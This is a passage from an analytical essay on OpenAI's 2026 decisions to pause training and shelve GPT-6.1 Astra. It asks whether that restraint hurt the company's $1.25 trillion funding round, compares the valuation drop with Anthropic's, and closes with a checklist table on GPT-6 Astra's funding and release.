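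Loosemore and Goertzel left this possibility out because they saw a lack of investment as the obstacle. They expected development to go as fast as people and hardware allowed once the money arrived. Google kept developing LaMDA while withholding it. OpenAI went further in 2026 by interrupting training.

### Did restraint cost OpenAI money?

The reported reasons for OpenAI's disappointing round do not include its largest pause, which came just before it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, shares in AI companies had fallen sharply, and investors were worried about the cost of data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. OpenAI had also begun seeking the money within days of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, when it evidently still thought a $1.4 trillion valuation was realistic.

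A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that investors were not punishing OpenAI for shelving its new model. NDTV reports that the valuation investors were discussing for Anthropic fell from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion, a drop of 13–20%. OpenAI's fell about 11%, from the $1.4 trillion it wanted to $1.25 trillion. If investors had been punishing OpenAI, its valuation should probably have fallen further than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had released a flagship model in September. The comparison is rough, because all but one of these figures were hopes or opening offers, and Anthropic had paused some work too.

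Restraint may still have had indirect effects, because a shelved model earns nothing and a company that keeps stopping its training has less use for the expensive data centres that investors were already worried about. Calling a model too dangerous to release may also be good advertising. That could explain a short launch delay, but it's a weaker explanation for a pause in training, which leaves costly chips idle.

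By December the pauses looked more like delays than a change of direction. OpenAI had at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, but now Amazon's cloud customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and fixes security weaknesses. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman told an Amazon conference on 1 December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe. He expected progress to speed up again in 2027.

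### The checklist for GPT-6 Astra

| | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | 3 September 2026 in public, and earlier to testers |
| First money afterwards | $11 billion by 6 November 2026, the first part of a funding round |
| First large sum | $122 billion in March 2026, before the release |
| Did people who could pay see it? | Yes, but most of the money came before they could |
| Did they believe it? | They believed that it was useful, but experts disagreed about whether it was AGI |
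| Did they know of a use? | Yes, in programming, office work and research |
| Could the owner expect to profit? | Uncertain; OpenAI had large revenue and large losses |
| Could anyone afford the next stage? | Yes |
| Did law and owner permit it? | The US government did; OpenAI paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Length and cause of delay | None in funding; weeks or months in training and releases, because of safety and security |
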